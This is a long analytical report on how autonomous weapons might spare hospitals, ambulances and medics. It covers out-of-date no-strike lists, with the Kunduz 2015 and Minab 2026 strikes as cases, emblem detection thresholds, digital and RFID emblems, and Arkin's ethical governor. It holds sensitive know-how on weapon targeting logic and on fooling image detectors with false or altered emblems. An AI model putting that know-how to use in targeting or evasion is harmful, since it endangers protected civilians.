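| Nobody listed the site | There is no record to match | A hospital in a health ministry's register or on a public map has no entry |
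| The entry is out of date | The record still shows the building's former function | Recent images contradict the record, or nobody has confirmed it for years |
| The coordinates or outline are wrong | The aim point lies outside the listed area | The listed point falls on a road or field, or the outline omits a wing |
| The list is not on the aircraft or weapon | There is nothing on board to compare with | The loading log shows no list, or one older than the latest change |
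| A clinic or ambulance has moved | The list protects the old location | Staff no longer answer at the listed address, or patients are going to an unlisted one |

Humanitarian notification reduces the first problem unevenly. A large international charity may have someone whose job is to talk to foreign governments, but a village clinic probably doesn't, and doctors treating casualties in a flat may not want anyone to know where they are. A list built from notifications will therefore tend to include the best-connected medical providers and miss improvised ones.

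A check can also fail when every entry on the list is correct and up to date, because staff check the place they intend to strike and the weapon may be aimed somewhere else. The error shows up as a difference between the coordinates staff checked and those of the actual aim point. This happened in Kunduz with an aircraft that had no list on board.

### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma centre in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. Taliban fighters had overrun the city, and American special forces were helping Afghan troops retake it. At about 2:08 a.m., an American AC-130U gunship opened fire on the hospital. The gunship had a human crew and was not an autonomous weapon.

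U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) contains the inquiry that Major General William Hickman completed on 11 November 2015. His team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* reports the team's findings that MSF had given several American officials the correct coordinates for the hospital and that the military had properly entered it in its no-strike database.

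The notification had gone through informal channels. Jeong (2016), in *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing*, reports that MSF's liaison with the US government, Andres Romero, sent the coordinates to Carter Malkasian, an adviser to the country's top military officer. Malkasian asked whether the Taliban had overrun the hospital, and Romero told him they had not. That answer apparently never reached the special forces in Kunduz. Another MSF representative tried and failed to reach the American counterterrorism mission in Afghanistan, and assumed he had done enough.

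The list didn't reach the aircraft either. According to The Washington Times (2016), the special forces had several chances to include the no-strike list in their plan for retaking the city, but nobody did. The newspaper quotes the official report, which described the list as "available but not considered". An officer in the operations centre remembered seeing the hospital's coordinates on a piece of paper at least two days before the strike. The crew took off 69 minutes early to help troops in trouble and had no time to load more data. The aircraft's satellite radio failed on the way, so nobody could send the list during the flight.

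After a missile was fired at the aircraft, the crew moved several miles away from the city centre, and the targeting system became misaligned. When the crew entered the coordinates that the ground force had sent for a Taliban-held building, the system pointed to an open field. The crew then looked for a building that fitted the ground force's description and settled on the hospital, which generally matched but was about 400 metres from the real target, according to PBS's *Pentagon hospital bombing due to U.S. offensive strike to assist Afghan forces*. The investigators noted that the hospital had no emblem that the crew could readily see at night. They also found that nobody was shooting from it, as The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reports.

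If staff had checked the ground force's coordinates against the no-strike list, they would probably have found no conflict, because those coordinates belonged to the intended target. The hospital's entry could have stopped the attack only if somebody had compared it with the building in the gunsight. The crew couldn't do this because they had neither a list on board nor an accurate reading of where the guns were pointing. The open field was their best warning, since it showed that the coordinates and the sensors did not match, but the crew resolved the mismatch by relying on a verbal description.

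MSF began calling American officials at about 2:19. Officers passed the messages through several levels of command, and the firing stopped at about 2:38, after the gunship had been attacking the hospital for half an hour. Investigators counted at least 30 dead. MSF later raised the number to 42, which Central Command said nobody had independently verified.

The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. But investigators found that none of them knew they were attacking a hospital, and did not call the strike a war crime. The military considered sixteen people for discipline, and penalties ranged from counselling to removal from command. Doctors Without Borders still wanted to know who, if anyone, could see the intended target, how often Afghan forces had warned that the aircraft was hitting the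 wrong place, and why nobody had called off the attack sooner.

After the airstrike, the US military verified the coordinates of MSF and similar facilities in Afghanistan and began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). It also gave MSF's leaders a way to contact the American command centre directly. Loading the list before take-off ensures that the crew has it even if the radio fails. But this would not have realigned the targeting system, and a crew that misjudged its aim point could still have checked the wrong location against a perfect list.

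### Minab, 28 February 2026

Missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons on the first morning of the American and Israeli air campaign. The reported error was in the database itself, whereas in Kunduz the database was right but the crew could not use it. The school was not a medical site, but a clinic and pharmacy stood next to it, and a pharmacy technician was among the dead. Nobody has shown that an autonomous weapon was involved. The evidence suggests that the missiles were Tomahawk cruise missiles, and officers reportedly prepared the coordinates.

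The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, says that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, and the watchtowers came down. The site also gained three entrances for the public, markings for a playing field in the yard, and blue and pink walls. Commercial satellite images showed these changes. But the DIA's target data still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that data without checking it against recent images.

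The number of deaths is uncertain, partly because the explosions left many bodies unidentifiable at first.

- Iranian state media gave a figure of 168.
- In April the prosecutor of Minab County, Ebrahim Taheri, revised that figure to 156. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, the pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus.
- Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian deaths in war, lists at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. An older passage in the same record still gives 152 and 117.
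- Just Security gives at least 165.

Airwars relies on names it can trace in independent sources, so its figure is a minimum. The prosecutor's count is close to Airwars's, and the higher numbers mostly match the toll that the prosecutor revised.

#### Why the later checks did not help

If staff had drawn up the no-strike list from function codes, as the 2015 instruction describes, a search for schools would have missed a building with a naval base's code. An estimate of collateral damage would have counted civilians near the target but treated the school as part of it. A lawyer assessing whether the expected harm was excessive would have started from the same estimate. A legal review that relied on the DIA's classification would not have exposed the error, as Just Security points out, and the missiles then flew accurately to the coordinates.

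Several checks give much more protection than one only if their errors are independent. Suppose two reviewers each overlook one error in ten. If they work from separate evidence, both will overlook the same error about once in a hundred cases. If they read the same database field, both will overlook it once in ten, and the second review adds no protection. An audit can detect a shared source by tracing where the information behind each approval came from. In a case like Minab, the target list, the damage estimate and the legal opinion would all lead back to one old record.

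Recent images are an independent source, but someone has to check them for changes in how the target is used. The 2015 instruction says images for estimating collateral damage should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. A footnote adds that this is not a standard for refreshing databases. An analyst could therefore use last week's image to count the houses around a target without checking whether the target itself had become a school. The problem is older than Minab. Just Security compares it with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which reportedly resulted from an outdated map.

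The same error could affect a hospital in a former barracks. A protected-target constraint that relied on the list would then not block a strike on it.

#### Artificial intelligence, intent and the inquiry

American investigators were reportedly examining whether AI software that analyses maps and images had contributed to the error, which officials called unlikely. Just Security suggests that if the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, or a similar tool had taken in the old codes without checking them, it might have given the existing mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is a hypothesis, and no published finding shows that it happened. Maven is a decision-support system, and even if investigators confirmed the hypothesis, people would still have approved the target.

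One account that Airwars quotes claims that the second missile deliberately targeted pupils who had survived the first. The principal had moved a group of children to the prayer room and was calling their parents when the next missile struck it. Witnesses and officials disagree about whether there were two missiles or three.

Repeated hits show that the attackers meant to destroy the building, but not that they knew it was a school. Officers who believed it was part of a naval base might have assigned it several missiles in advance. Just Security says investigators should establish whether anyone reassessed the target after the first explosion and before the later missiles, since failing to do so may have breached the duty to take constant care. It finds no sign in the reported facts that anyone involved knew about the school, so it considers a war crimes prosecution, which would require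 intent, unlikely. It says a charge of dereliction of duty is possible under American military law. It also concludes that failing to verify the data was probably unlawful even if nobody intended to hit a school.

The explanation that the label was outdated comes from news reports about a preliminary American inquiry. The military had neither formally completed nor published that inquiry when Just Security wrote its analysis. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. As of June 2026, according to Airwars, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The outdated label is the best-supported explanation so far, but outsiders cannot yet check it against the documents.

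### How quickly a list becomes wrong

A simple calculation shows how much the list depends on updates. Suppose a region has 1,000 medical sites and the list is perfect on the first day. Each month 1 per cent of sites close and another 1 per cent move. Enough new ones open to keep the total at 1,000, and nobody updates the list. These rates are invented, since real ones will vary from war to war.

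If the list is not updated and a fraction *r* of the entries that are still correct become wrong each month because sites close or move, the share of wrong entries after *n* months is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 2 per cent a month, 11.4 per cent of the list is wrong after six months and 21.5 per cent after twelve.

| Sites closing or moving each month | Wrong after 6 months | Wrong after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
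| 1% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 46.0% |

At 2 per cent a month, 114 of the 1,000 entries lead to places with no medical site after six months. Because the number of working sites has stayed at 1,000, 114 of them have no correct entry. An entry for an empty building may make an army spare it unnecessarily, while a missing entry leaves patients without the protection of the list. A reviewer who checks only the listed addresses will find the empty buildings but none of the missing clinics. Finding those requires an independent source, such as ambulance records or a survey of where patients go.

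The calculation probably understates the danger. It treats every site as equally likely to move, but a field post near the front will usually move more often than a university hospital far behind it, and is also closer to the targets. Moves also come in clusters. If a front line shifts and thirty clinics relocate in a week, a monthly average will not show the worst days. Buildings far from any fighting may change so slowly that nobody thinks to check them. Even at 0.1 per cent a month, about 11 per cent of a list would be wrong after ten years, roughly as much as after six months at the wartime rate of 2 per cent.

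If staff corrected the whole list every month, no more than 2 per cent of it would be wrong at any time in this example. For an autonomous weapon, however, the relevant date is when its own copy was last updated. Outdated entries are a minor problem for a loitering munition that flies for an hour with a list updated that morning. A weapon that stays active for six months without a data link would carry the errors shown in the table, even if headquarters kept its own copy perfect.

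No realistic update schedule could keep the list accurate for moving ambulances. A list can include the ambulance station, but an ambulance on the road may be several streets away by the time someone has entered its position. Unless the ambulance continuously transmits its location to the weapon, the weapon can avoid hitting it only by recognising it.

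## Recognising emblems, ambulances and medics by sensor

Designers who want a weapon to recognise an ambulance by sensor usually start with the protective emblem, because it is a simple shape in known colours and cameras in ordinary cars can already read road signs. The software then passes its finding to a veto function, which can stop a strike but not start one.

### From a picture to "emblem, 0.8"

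To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. A detector is a neural network that has learned from many pictures in which people drew boxes around objects and named them. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, used a standard one called Faster R-CNN. Its first layers turn the grid into a map of patterns such as edges, corners and patches of colour. A second part proposes rectangles that might contain an object. A third part gives each rectangle a raw number *z* for every label it knows, including "background", and converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

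score for label *k* = e^(*z*ₖ) ÷ the sum of e^(*z*ⱼ) over all labels *j*

Suppose a rectangle gets 1.4 for "emblem" and 0 for "background", the only two labels. Since e^1.4 is about 4.06 and e^0 is 1, the score for "emblem" is 4.06 ÷ (4.06 + 1), or about 0.8.

A network's score of 80 per cent for an emblem can overstate the chance that one is present. If half the training pictures showed an emblem but only one vehicle in a hundred on the real road carries one, far fewer than 80 per cent of the rectangles the network marks with this score will contain one. The network can also assign only the labels it has learned. If it learned only red crosses, it may well classify a red crescent as background.

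The threshold is the score at which the software reports an emblem. At a threshold of 0.7 the rectangle above counts as an emblem, and at 0.9 it doesn't. Lowering the threshold catches more faded and distant crosses, but also more red-and-white shop signs. Raising it removes the shop signs but loses some of the crosses. A better detector makes fewer of these mistakes, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

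### What researchers have shown

Devitt and colleagues ran their detector on video of a mobile military hospital, and it marked the red crosses on tents and trucks. The software could infer that a cross was on a tent when the box around the cross lay inside the box around the tent. Their paper also shows trials by two companies on signs of surrender, in which a detector picked out a person with a white flag and people with their hands up, away from a rifle.

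This shows that an ordinary detector can find the emblem, but not how often. The paper reports no miss rate (the share of protected targets that a system fails to recognise), false alarm rate or threshold, so a buyer could not tell whether the detector misses one marked truck in a hundred or one in three.

The paper suggests that the technology might have saved medical workers in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition hit hospitals that displayed a red crescent and had reported their locations. That is plausible if a pilot overlooked a crescent that was visible. But the technology was demonstrated on red crosses, and the paper notes that a coloured marking may not help a pilot using an infrared sensor.

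Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, who work at German military universities and colleges, make the most detailed proposal for new kinds of emblem in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023). They describe how to collect images and train a recogniser, but report no trial of one, so they give no miss rate either.

### How 95 per cent becomes 57

Suppose a manufacturer does measure its detector and finds that it recognises 95 per cent of visible emblems. The word "visible" matters here. To build the test, people went through pictures and marked every emblem they could see, so the 95 per cent leaves out every ambulance whose emblem faced away from the camera or lay under mud. If the emblem is visible in only 60 per cent of a weapon's approaches to marked vehicles, the veto protects

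0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

or 57 per cent of them. The test report still says 95, and it is accurate about what it measured. A reviewer can find the problem by asking what the percentage is a percentage of.

Filming the vehicle for longer helps only to a limited extent, because misses in successive frames are not independent. If each frame had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing the emblem, the chance of missing it in two frames would be 0.25 per cent. But mud on the cross in the first frame is still there in the second, and the missing 40 per cent will not appear unless the weapon sees the vehicle from another side.

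A human operator could catch some of what the detector misses. Devitt and colleagues tabulate the outcomes when an operator and a machine each either recognise or fail to recognise that an object is protected, and the object is harmed only if both fail. If the operator overlooked 20 per cent of marked vehicles, the detector missed 43 per cent, and their errors were independent, both would miss about 9 per cent (0.20 × 0.43). The real figure would be higher, because mud would hide the cross from both. An autonomous weapon has no operator looking at the particular vehicle, so its miss rate stays at 43 per cent.

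Unmarked medical vehicles lower the share again. Suppose a weapon meets 1,000 vehicles that fit its target profile. Of these, 950 are military vehicles it may lawfully attack and 50 are medical. Forty of the medical vehicles carry an emblem and ten don't. The table shows three possible thresholds. Its rates are all invented, and it ignores medical vehicles that a false alarm would spare by luck.

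| Threshold | Visible emblems found | Marked vehicles spared | All medical vehicles spared | Military vehicles spared by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 23 of 40 (57%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 76 of 950 (8%) |
| 0.7 | 80% | 19 of 40 (48%) | 19 of 50 (38%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| 0.9 | 60% | 14 of 40 (36%) | 14 of 50 (29%) | 5 of 950 (0.5%) |

At the lowest threshold, more than three in four vetoes stop a lawful strike. The unit using the weapon will notice these errors, because enemy carriers that should have been destroyed are still moving. It probably won't notice when the detector fails to recognise an ambulance, because the ambulance is logged as a destroyed carrier and the entry stays that way unless somebody inspects the wreck.

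Nearly all the complaints will be about false alarms. Raising the veto threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 allows 57 more lawful strikes but also allows strikes on three or four more ambulances, and the person who sets the threshold is told only the first number. The fewer ambulances there are on a road, the larger the share of vetoes that are false, and the stronger the pressure to raise the threshold. A record of threshold changes would expose this, particularly if each change cites false alarms and none cites a new measurement of missed ambulances.

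### What distance and heat do to a red cross

The 60 per cent in the example may be too high. In 1989 and 1990 the ICRC worked with the Swiss army to test how visible the emblem was to human observers. *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports* (Cauderay, 1990) reports the results.

| Observation | Emblem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From an aircraft, naked eye, fair weather | 1 m, on an ambulance | Not visible at 1,000 m, the shortest distance tried |
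| The same | 5 m flag | Not recognisable at 3,000 m |
| The same | 10 m flag | Not visible at 5,000 m |
| From the ground, naked eye, overcast day | Armbands, tabards and helmets | Certain only at 100 m |
| From the ground, image intensifier, rainy night | 1 m boards | Most recognisable at up to 200 m |
| From the ground, thermal camera | The same boards | Crosses invisible even at 50 m |

Cauderay adds that the weather is as good as it was on the first flight only about one day in five. The red crescent was much harder to recognise than the red cross at the same size and distance, so even a detector trained on both may protect some countries' ambulances less well than others'.

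A modern camera with a zoom lens sees much further than a pilot could with the naked eye in 1989, and a small drone may come very close before it strikes. But in an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers an angle of 30 degrees, a one-metre emblem is still only about 18 pixels across at 200 metres. At a kilometre it is fewer than four, which is hardly enough to tell a cross from a smudge. A weapon that has to recognise the emblem from that distance will need a narrower view or a bigger emblem.

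Thermal imaging cameras usually can't pick out a painted red cross, even with better lenses. Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, explains that these cameras register differences in temperature, not colour. The red paint and the white paint around it are normally equally warm, so the cross disappears into its background. In Cauderay's tests, heat from the vehicles' engines also obscured it. Radar has a similar limitation because it measures an object's echo, which a coat of paint barely changes.

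A weapon may well carry thermal sensors because they work at night and through smoke. An army could approve a veto on attacks against medics and ambulances after testing it on colour pictures, then use it on a weapon that finds its targets at night by their heat. The sign of this failure is that the test report names a different sensor from the one that guides the weapon.

### Medics who take the cross off

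Some Ukrainian medics, like the Danish forces in Afghanistan, have decided that the emblem makes medics less safe. In November 2022 the charity Medics4Ukraine, which trains combat medics, told The Sunday Post that Ukrainian military doctors, nurses and paramedics were removing red crosses from their uniforms so that Russian troops could not pick them out (*Russian forces deliberately target Ukraine medical staff*). In a video described in the International Business Times' *Ukraine Army Medics 'Primary Targets Of Russian Snipers' Despite Geneva Convention Protection*, a Ukrainian medic gave the same reason for removing every sign of his job. The Ukrainian General Staff, which has an interest in showing Russian crimes, published the video. Neither article includes a figure for how many medics do this.

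*Footage reveals Russian drone strike on marked medical convoy* (2025), by CIR, an organisation that verifies war footage, says that volunteers who evacuate people near the front regularly use unmarked vehicles, which makes attacks on them hard to verify. The Kyiv Independent (2026) describes other humanitarian vehicles that still display markings, although the markings offer only limited protection.

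The fear has some basis. The Ukrainian Red Cross (2025) reported that on 15 September 2025 a drone hit a clearly marked vehicle in the Kherson region and injured two staff members returning from a session on mine risks. In April 2025 a drone narrowly missed the first of three evacuation vehicles near Myrnohrad, in the Donetsk region, and wounded two people. CIR found that all three vehicles had red crosses on them. A person was apparently steering the Myrnohrad drone by video, and nothing in the Red Cross account suggests that the Kherson drone chose its own target, so neither case tests a protected-target constraint.

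The Myrnohrad convoy shows how a sensible precaution against drones can make the emblem less effective. One van seems to have had jamming equipment on its roof. CIR thinks this equipment may have led the operator to mistake the convoy for a military one, and notes that jamming can also degrade the picture a drone sends back. A detector on board the drone would process the picture before jamming could degrade it in transmission. But it could make the same mistake as the operator if it had learned to associate rooftop antennas with military vehicles.

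A veto that looks only for emblems doesn't protect a medic who has taken his off, or an unmarked flat where doctors treat casualties. Even if the veto works well, it can't restore the medic's trust in the emblem. He removed it because he expects some of the enemy to aim at it, and he can't tell which of the drones above him have a veto.

### Signals that the treaty already allows

Annex I of Additional Protocol I lets medical services supplement the painted emblem. The amended text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996), recommends painting the red over a black primer to make the emblem easier to recognise, especially with infrared instruments. But "infrared" covers quite different devices. One of Cauderay's boards had red paint over black, and its cross was clear through an image intensifier, which amplifies faint light,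 but invisible to a thermal camera.

The ICRC tried using heat-reflecting adhesive tape to make the emblem visible to thermal cameras. The tape gives the cross a different apparent temperature from the white around it, especially when the tape faces the sky. In November 1995 an aircraft with a thermal camera flew over a roof with four taped flags, between two and ten metres wide, and Loye calls the results very encouraging by day and by night. Overnight dew made the crosses fainter. An earlier trial on a lifeboat went badly, with a small cross, steady rain, thick cloud and a sea of uniform temperature. Loye concluded that medical units should fit the tape wherever armed forces use thermal cameras. The tape can't help a crew that wants to stay hidden, and a detector would still need to be trained to recognise a taped cross in thermal images.

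The Annex also provides for signals that don't depend on anyone seeing a shape.

- Medical vehicles should show a flashing blue light. In Cauderay's tests, observers could identify one on a helicopter from as far as 10 kilometres at dusk and at night, but from no more than about 1.5 kilometres by day.
- A medical transport can broadcast a radio message in English with its position, the number and type of its vehicles, its route and its expected times.
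- Aircraft and other medical transports can carry a radar transponder, which answers a radar pulse with a code. The authorities should assign the code and notify all parties to the conflict.

Sweden refused to accept the new wording on lights and radio. Its experts warned that a blue glass dome absorbs more heat than other colours and can shatter in the cold air at high altitude.

An autonomous weapon could in principle read a transponder code more reliably than a muddy cross. But the Annex does not require an electronic system specifically for medical vehicles on land. The warring parties may set one up by special agreement, which they would have to reach before the war or while fighting each other. The Annex also does not require weapons to have a receiver or software that treats these signals as a reason to hold fire, and the signals are of no use without both.

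### Beacons, a database and tags on rifles

Hinck and colleagues want to combine several signals. A weapon approaching a hospital under their scheme would go through these steps:

1. The hospital transmits a radar signal, which the weapon receives.
2. The weapon finds its own position by GPS and works out where the signal came from.
3. It asks a database whether a protected facility is registered at that position.
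4. It sends a radio query to a tag at the hospital, which replies with its stored identity.
5. The weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the protected area.

The tag uses radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in many access cards. Each step checks the one before, so a stray radar signal would not be enough to stop an attack. But each step can also fail. If the beacon, the database link and the tag each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently, all three would work only 73 per cent of the time. Because a signal may be missing, the proposal includes sending unclear cases to a person. That requires a link to an operator, which a weapon that can't reach the database may also lack.

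A fast weapon would also have little time to act on an RFID signal. The paper puts the range of RFID at between a few metres and about two kilometres. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers two kilometres in eight seconds and ten metres in 0.04 seconds. A slow drone would have more time to respond.

A designer has to decide what the weapon does when it receives only some of the expected signals. If it needs all of them before it holds fire, any broken part exposes the hospital to attack. If one is enough, false or stray signals will stop more attacks, which the army may object to. The presumption in favour of civilian status points towards holding fire on one signal, at least for a building with no other sign of military use.

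Hinck and colleagues list other limits. States would have to fit every weapon with the sensors and software, and modify or retire the old ones. A state could switch the feature off and blame a software fault, and an enemy could block a hospital's signal. They also accept that the radar beacon will not work for paramedics on the move or for wounded soldiers.

For people, they propose reversing the rule, so that every weapon carries an RFID tag and an autonomous weapon treats anyone without a tag as protected. This is the right default because a surgeon without an assignment, a neighbour with a bleeding man in his car and a medic who has removed his emblem would be safe without having to display anything.

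A tag on a rifle is another proxy, and it can fail in both directions. Medics may lawfully carry light weapons, so a tag on a medic's pistol would remove her from the protected group. A soldier who collapsed beside his rifle would still be near a tag, and so would patients in an ambulance carrying their guns. One suggestion is that software might learn to tell injured soldiers from active ones by how their tags move, but a sentry sitting still might look much the same as a man who is bleeding.

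Conversely, a fighter whose weapon has no tag would be safe from attack. The scheme needs every manufacturer to fit tags and every army to add them to the weapons it already has. Tags make an army's own soldiers easier to find and attack, so an army that tagged its rifles while its enemy didn't would be worse off than if neither had. No state seems to have a reason to go first, and it would be hard to make armed groups with old rifles follow.

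The paper also suggests recognising a person's condition from the image itself. Software that estimates posture would learn from drone footage to tell people who are wounded or surrendering from those who are fighting. The example images, taken from YouTube, include wounded or dead soldiers and soldiers in hiding, all of whom may be lying still on the ground. The authors say the software must distinguish a casualty from a man in ambush, but they report no test of whether it can. *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024), the version in the International Review of the Red Cross, names the German defence ministry as the funder.

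### Emblems with certificates

Unlike a painted red cross, which anyone can copy, a digital emblem can carry proof of who issued it. Interest in protecting digital facilities grew after cyberattacks on hospitals. An attacker wouldn't see a cross painted on a server, but computer networks already have a way to check identities. A website presents a certificate signed by an organisation that the browser trusts, and the browser verifies the signature. The issuer can also revoke the certificate. Hinck and colleagues would apply this system to battlefield emblems, with a neutral body such as the ICRC at the top. An authority could then cancel a single misused emblem, or every emblem belonging to a party that abuses them.

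Using digitally signed emblems on roads rather than computer networks creates new difficulties. A standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while a passive RFID tag holds about one, so the certificate might not fit without compression. A weapon must also be able to receive updates to detect that an emblem has been revoked. One that has flown without a link since yesterday can verify an emblem issued today, because it already stores the key for checking the authority's signatures, but it will also accept an emblem that the authority cancelled this morning.

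The signature proves that an authority issued the emblem, but not that the vehicle carrying it is doing medical work today. A valid certificate is therefore better evidence than paint, though still a proxy for medical use. Someone also has to issue it, and the village clinic that never notified anyone of its location is unlikely to have one.

Devitt and colleagues prefer a shared ledger to a central authority. They build on the Whiteflag protocol, an open standard for messages such as "hospital here" or "medical convoy on this road". It stores the messages on a blockchain, a record that is copied across many computers and hard to alter, and that shows who sent each message. Developers had tested the protocol to level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which in effect meant that it worked but still needed trials in realistic operations. Hinck and colleagues doubt that a blockchain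 helps, because the parties would still have to agree on who may issue and cancel an emblem, and writing that agreement into software makes agreeing harder.

Whiteflag addresses one of the medics' fears, that an emblem will reveal their position, by letting a sender encrypt a message so that only trusted parties can read it. A radar beacon, by contrast, reveals the hospital to everyone within range. But an encrypted emblem can't stop an enemy's missile unless the enemy can read it, so the hospital must still trust the enemy with its position.

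### False emblems and altered ones

Using the emblem to shield fighters from attack is unlawful, and this misuse harms real medics even when it fails to protect the fighters. *Protection of medical personnel in armed conflicts* (Goniewicz and Goniewicz, 2013) reports that abuse of the emblem in Afghanistan left the parties unsure who was entitled to it, and that marked medical vehicles often became targets. *Hybrid warfare and counter-terrorism medicine* mentions ambulances "used as Trojan horses" in Ukraine but gives no details.

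An automatic veto could make such abuse more rewarding. A soldier who sees a red cross on a gun position can look again and decide that the emblem is false, but a weapon that stops at every emblem would spare the gun. Hinck and colleagues therefore expect that an electronic emblem that triggers such a veto could invite misuse. They add that this misuse would be harder to expose, because a radio signal can't be photographed and a drone with a poor link might never report that it had spared a target.

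Galliott and Scholz (2018), who support the veto, answer in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* that the law already bans this deception as perfidy and that a false emblem is conspicuous. Staff could check a suspicious site with the Red Cross and learn that the organisation has no hospital there. Their veto reacts only to an emblem that the people who chose the target did not expect, so a cross that those people have already investigated and found false won't stop the weapon.

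That answer works for the weapon they describe, which receives its target from outside, but not for an autonomous weapon, whose user has not chosen the particular object to attack. Nobody has formed an expectation about the next vehicle on the road, so any emblem on it is unexpected. The weapon must either spare everything that displays an emblem or determine without human help which emblems are genuine.

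Devitt and colleagues propose ways to judge whether an emblem is genuine. Software could notice that a red cross is on something with the outline of a tank, that no official beacon is transmitting, or that satellite images show military vehicles massing nearby. For a tank, the outline is good evidence. But an armoured ambulance can have the same outline as a troop carrier, and near the front it will often have troops around it and no beacon. A rule that treats this combination as a sign of fraud would remove protection from the ambulances that most need it. It is safer for the software to alert a person to such conflicts and hold fire until that person has looked. Some fighters would then escape behind false crosses. Unless the army openly accepts this military disadvantage, it will end up setting the threshold for rejecting an emblem to reduce these escapes.

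The opposite deception makes a real emblem unrecognisable to software, so that a weapon attacks a hospital it should have spared. Researchers have shown with road signs that small changes to a sign's surface, which a person would take for wear, can make an image classifier mistake it for a different sign. Galliott and Scholz reply with a second experiment, in which standard detectors identified the same altered signs correctly every time. The first team had cropped the pictures by hand before giving them to the classifier, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, from changing angles and distances.

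The second experiment reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because it tested particular alterations against the detectors of 2017, and a detector that withstood those may fail against others. Galliott and Scholz themselves ask for more research and would publish the software and training images so that outsiders can look for weaknesses. Devitt and colleagues add rules to protect training data from tampering. They also rely on other sources, such as a record of a hospital at the same location, to make a commander stop and think when the camera finds no emblem. An autonomous weapon has to carry that second source on board, and the source has to be able to block the strike without a commander.

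Smoke, shrapnel holes and a year of sun also change the surface of a cross, and they will affect many more ambulances than sabotage does. A manufacturer that tests only clean emblems has not measured the risk from either sabotage or ordinary damage.

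## Building the rule into the decision to fire

Other software has to turn a detector's output, such as "emblem, 0.8", into a decision to fire or hold. A designer can do this with a rule engine that works out whether the rules permit an attack, with a narrow veto that can only stop a strike, or by subtracting a penalty for harming protected people from the score that the system maximises.

The muddy ambulance from the opening case shows how these designs differ. Suppose a little red still shows through the mud, and the software estimates a 20 per cent chance that the vehicle is an ambulance and an 80 per cent chance that it is a troop carrier. Suppose too that the estimate is accurate, so one in five vehicles that look like this is an ambulance.

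### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the design of a rule engine called the ethical governor, with funding from the US Army Research Office. He hypothesized that robots could eventually behave more humanely in war than soldiers do. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as a component added between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

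The governor receives the proposed attack, sensor readings and data about the mission. It converts them into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility", and tests these against two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the army's rules of engagement. Obligations come from the rules of engagement alone and state when the robot has to use force. The checks run in this order:

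1. Confirm that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that there is a military need, and that somebody has assumed responsibility.
2. Check that the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty.
3. Check the prohibitions. If any of them applies, do not fire.
4. Check the obligations. If none of them applies, do not fire.
5. Search the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that will probably destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If none is proportionate, do not fire.
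6. Fire.

The output is either an attack, which the governor may have altered in step 5, or no attack and a report to the operator about the rule that blocked it. An earlier version of the main loop had no stop in step 5 and relied on a separate routine to report failure. A programmer who copied only the loop would have omitted the stop.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone that found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The rule for hospitals had no exceptions, even for misuse. The governor rejected every release position from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the flats, and chose one that might still kill the people in the taxi.

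The hospital rule in this simulation covered less than it seemed to, because it prohibited a strike only when the area of structural damage reached the hospital. The team assumed that the bomb could damage buildings up to about 150 metres away and harm non-combatants up to about 600 metres away. A paramedic unloading a patient 300 metres from the explosion would therefore have counted towards the casualties to minimise, but would not have triggered the prohibition.

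#### When the governor lacks information

Step 2 blocks an attack if the software is not certain enough about the target. Arkin and colleagues suggest that a robot below the certainty threshold should manoeuvre to get better information instead of "shooting first and asking questions later". In the case of the muddy ambulance, the software is 80 per cent sure that the vehicle is a troop carrier. A threshold of 90 per cent would stop the attack, while a threshold of 75 per cent would let it go on to be checked against the prohibitions.

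Missing information can have the opposite effect at step 3, because a prohibition applies only if the software has produced a statement that triggers it. Simple rule engines commonly treat a missing statement as false. If the governor does this and the map of hospitals fails to load, no target will count as "near a medical facility", and the hospital rule will never block an attack. The governor would then fire with no data on the hospital next door, even though it holds fire when unsure about the vehicle. A reviewer can detect this by disconnecting the map in a simulation and checking whether the governor still permits attacks.

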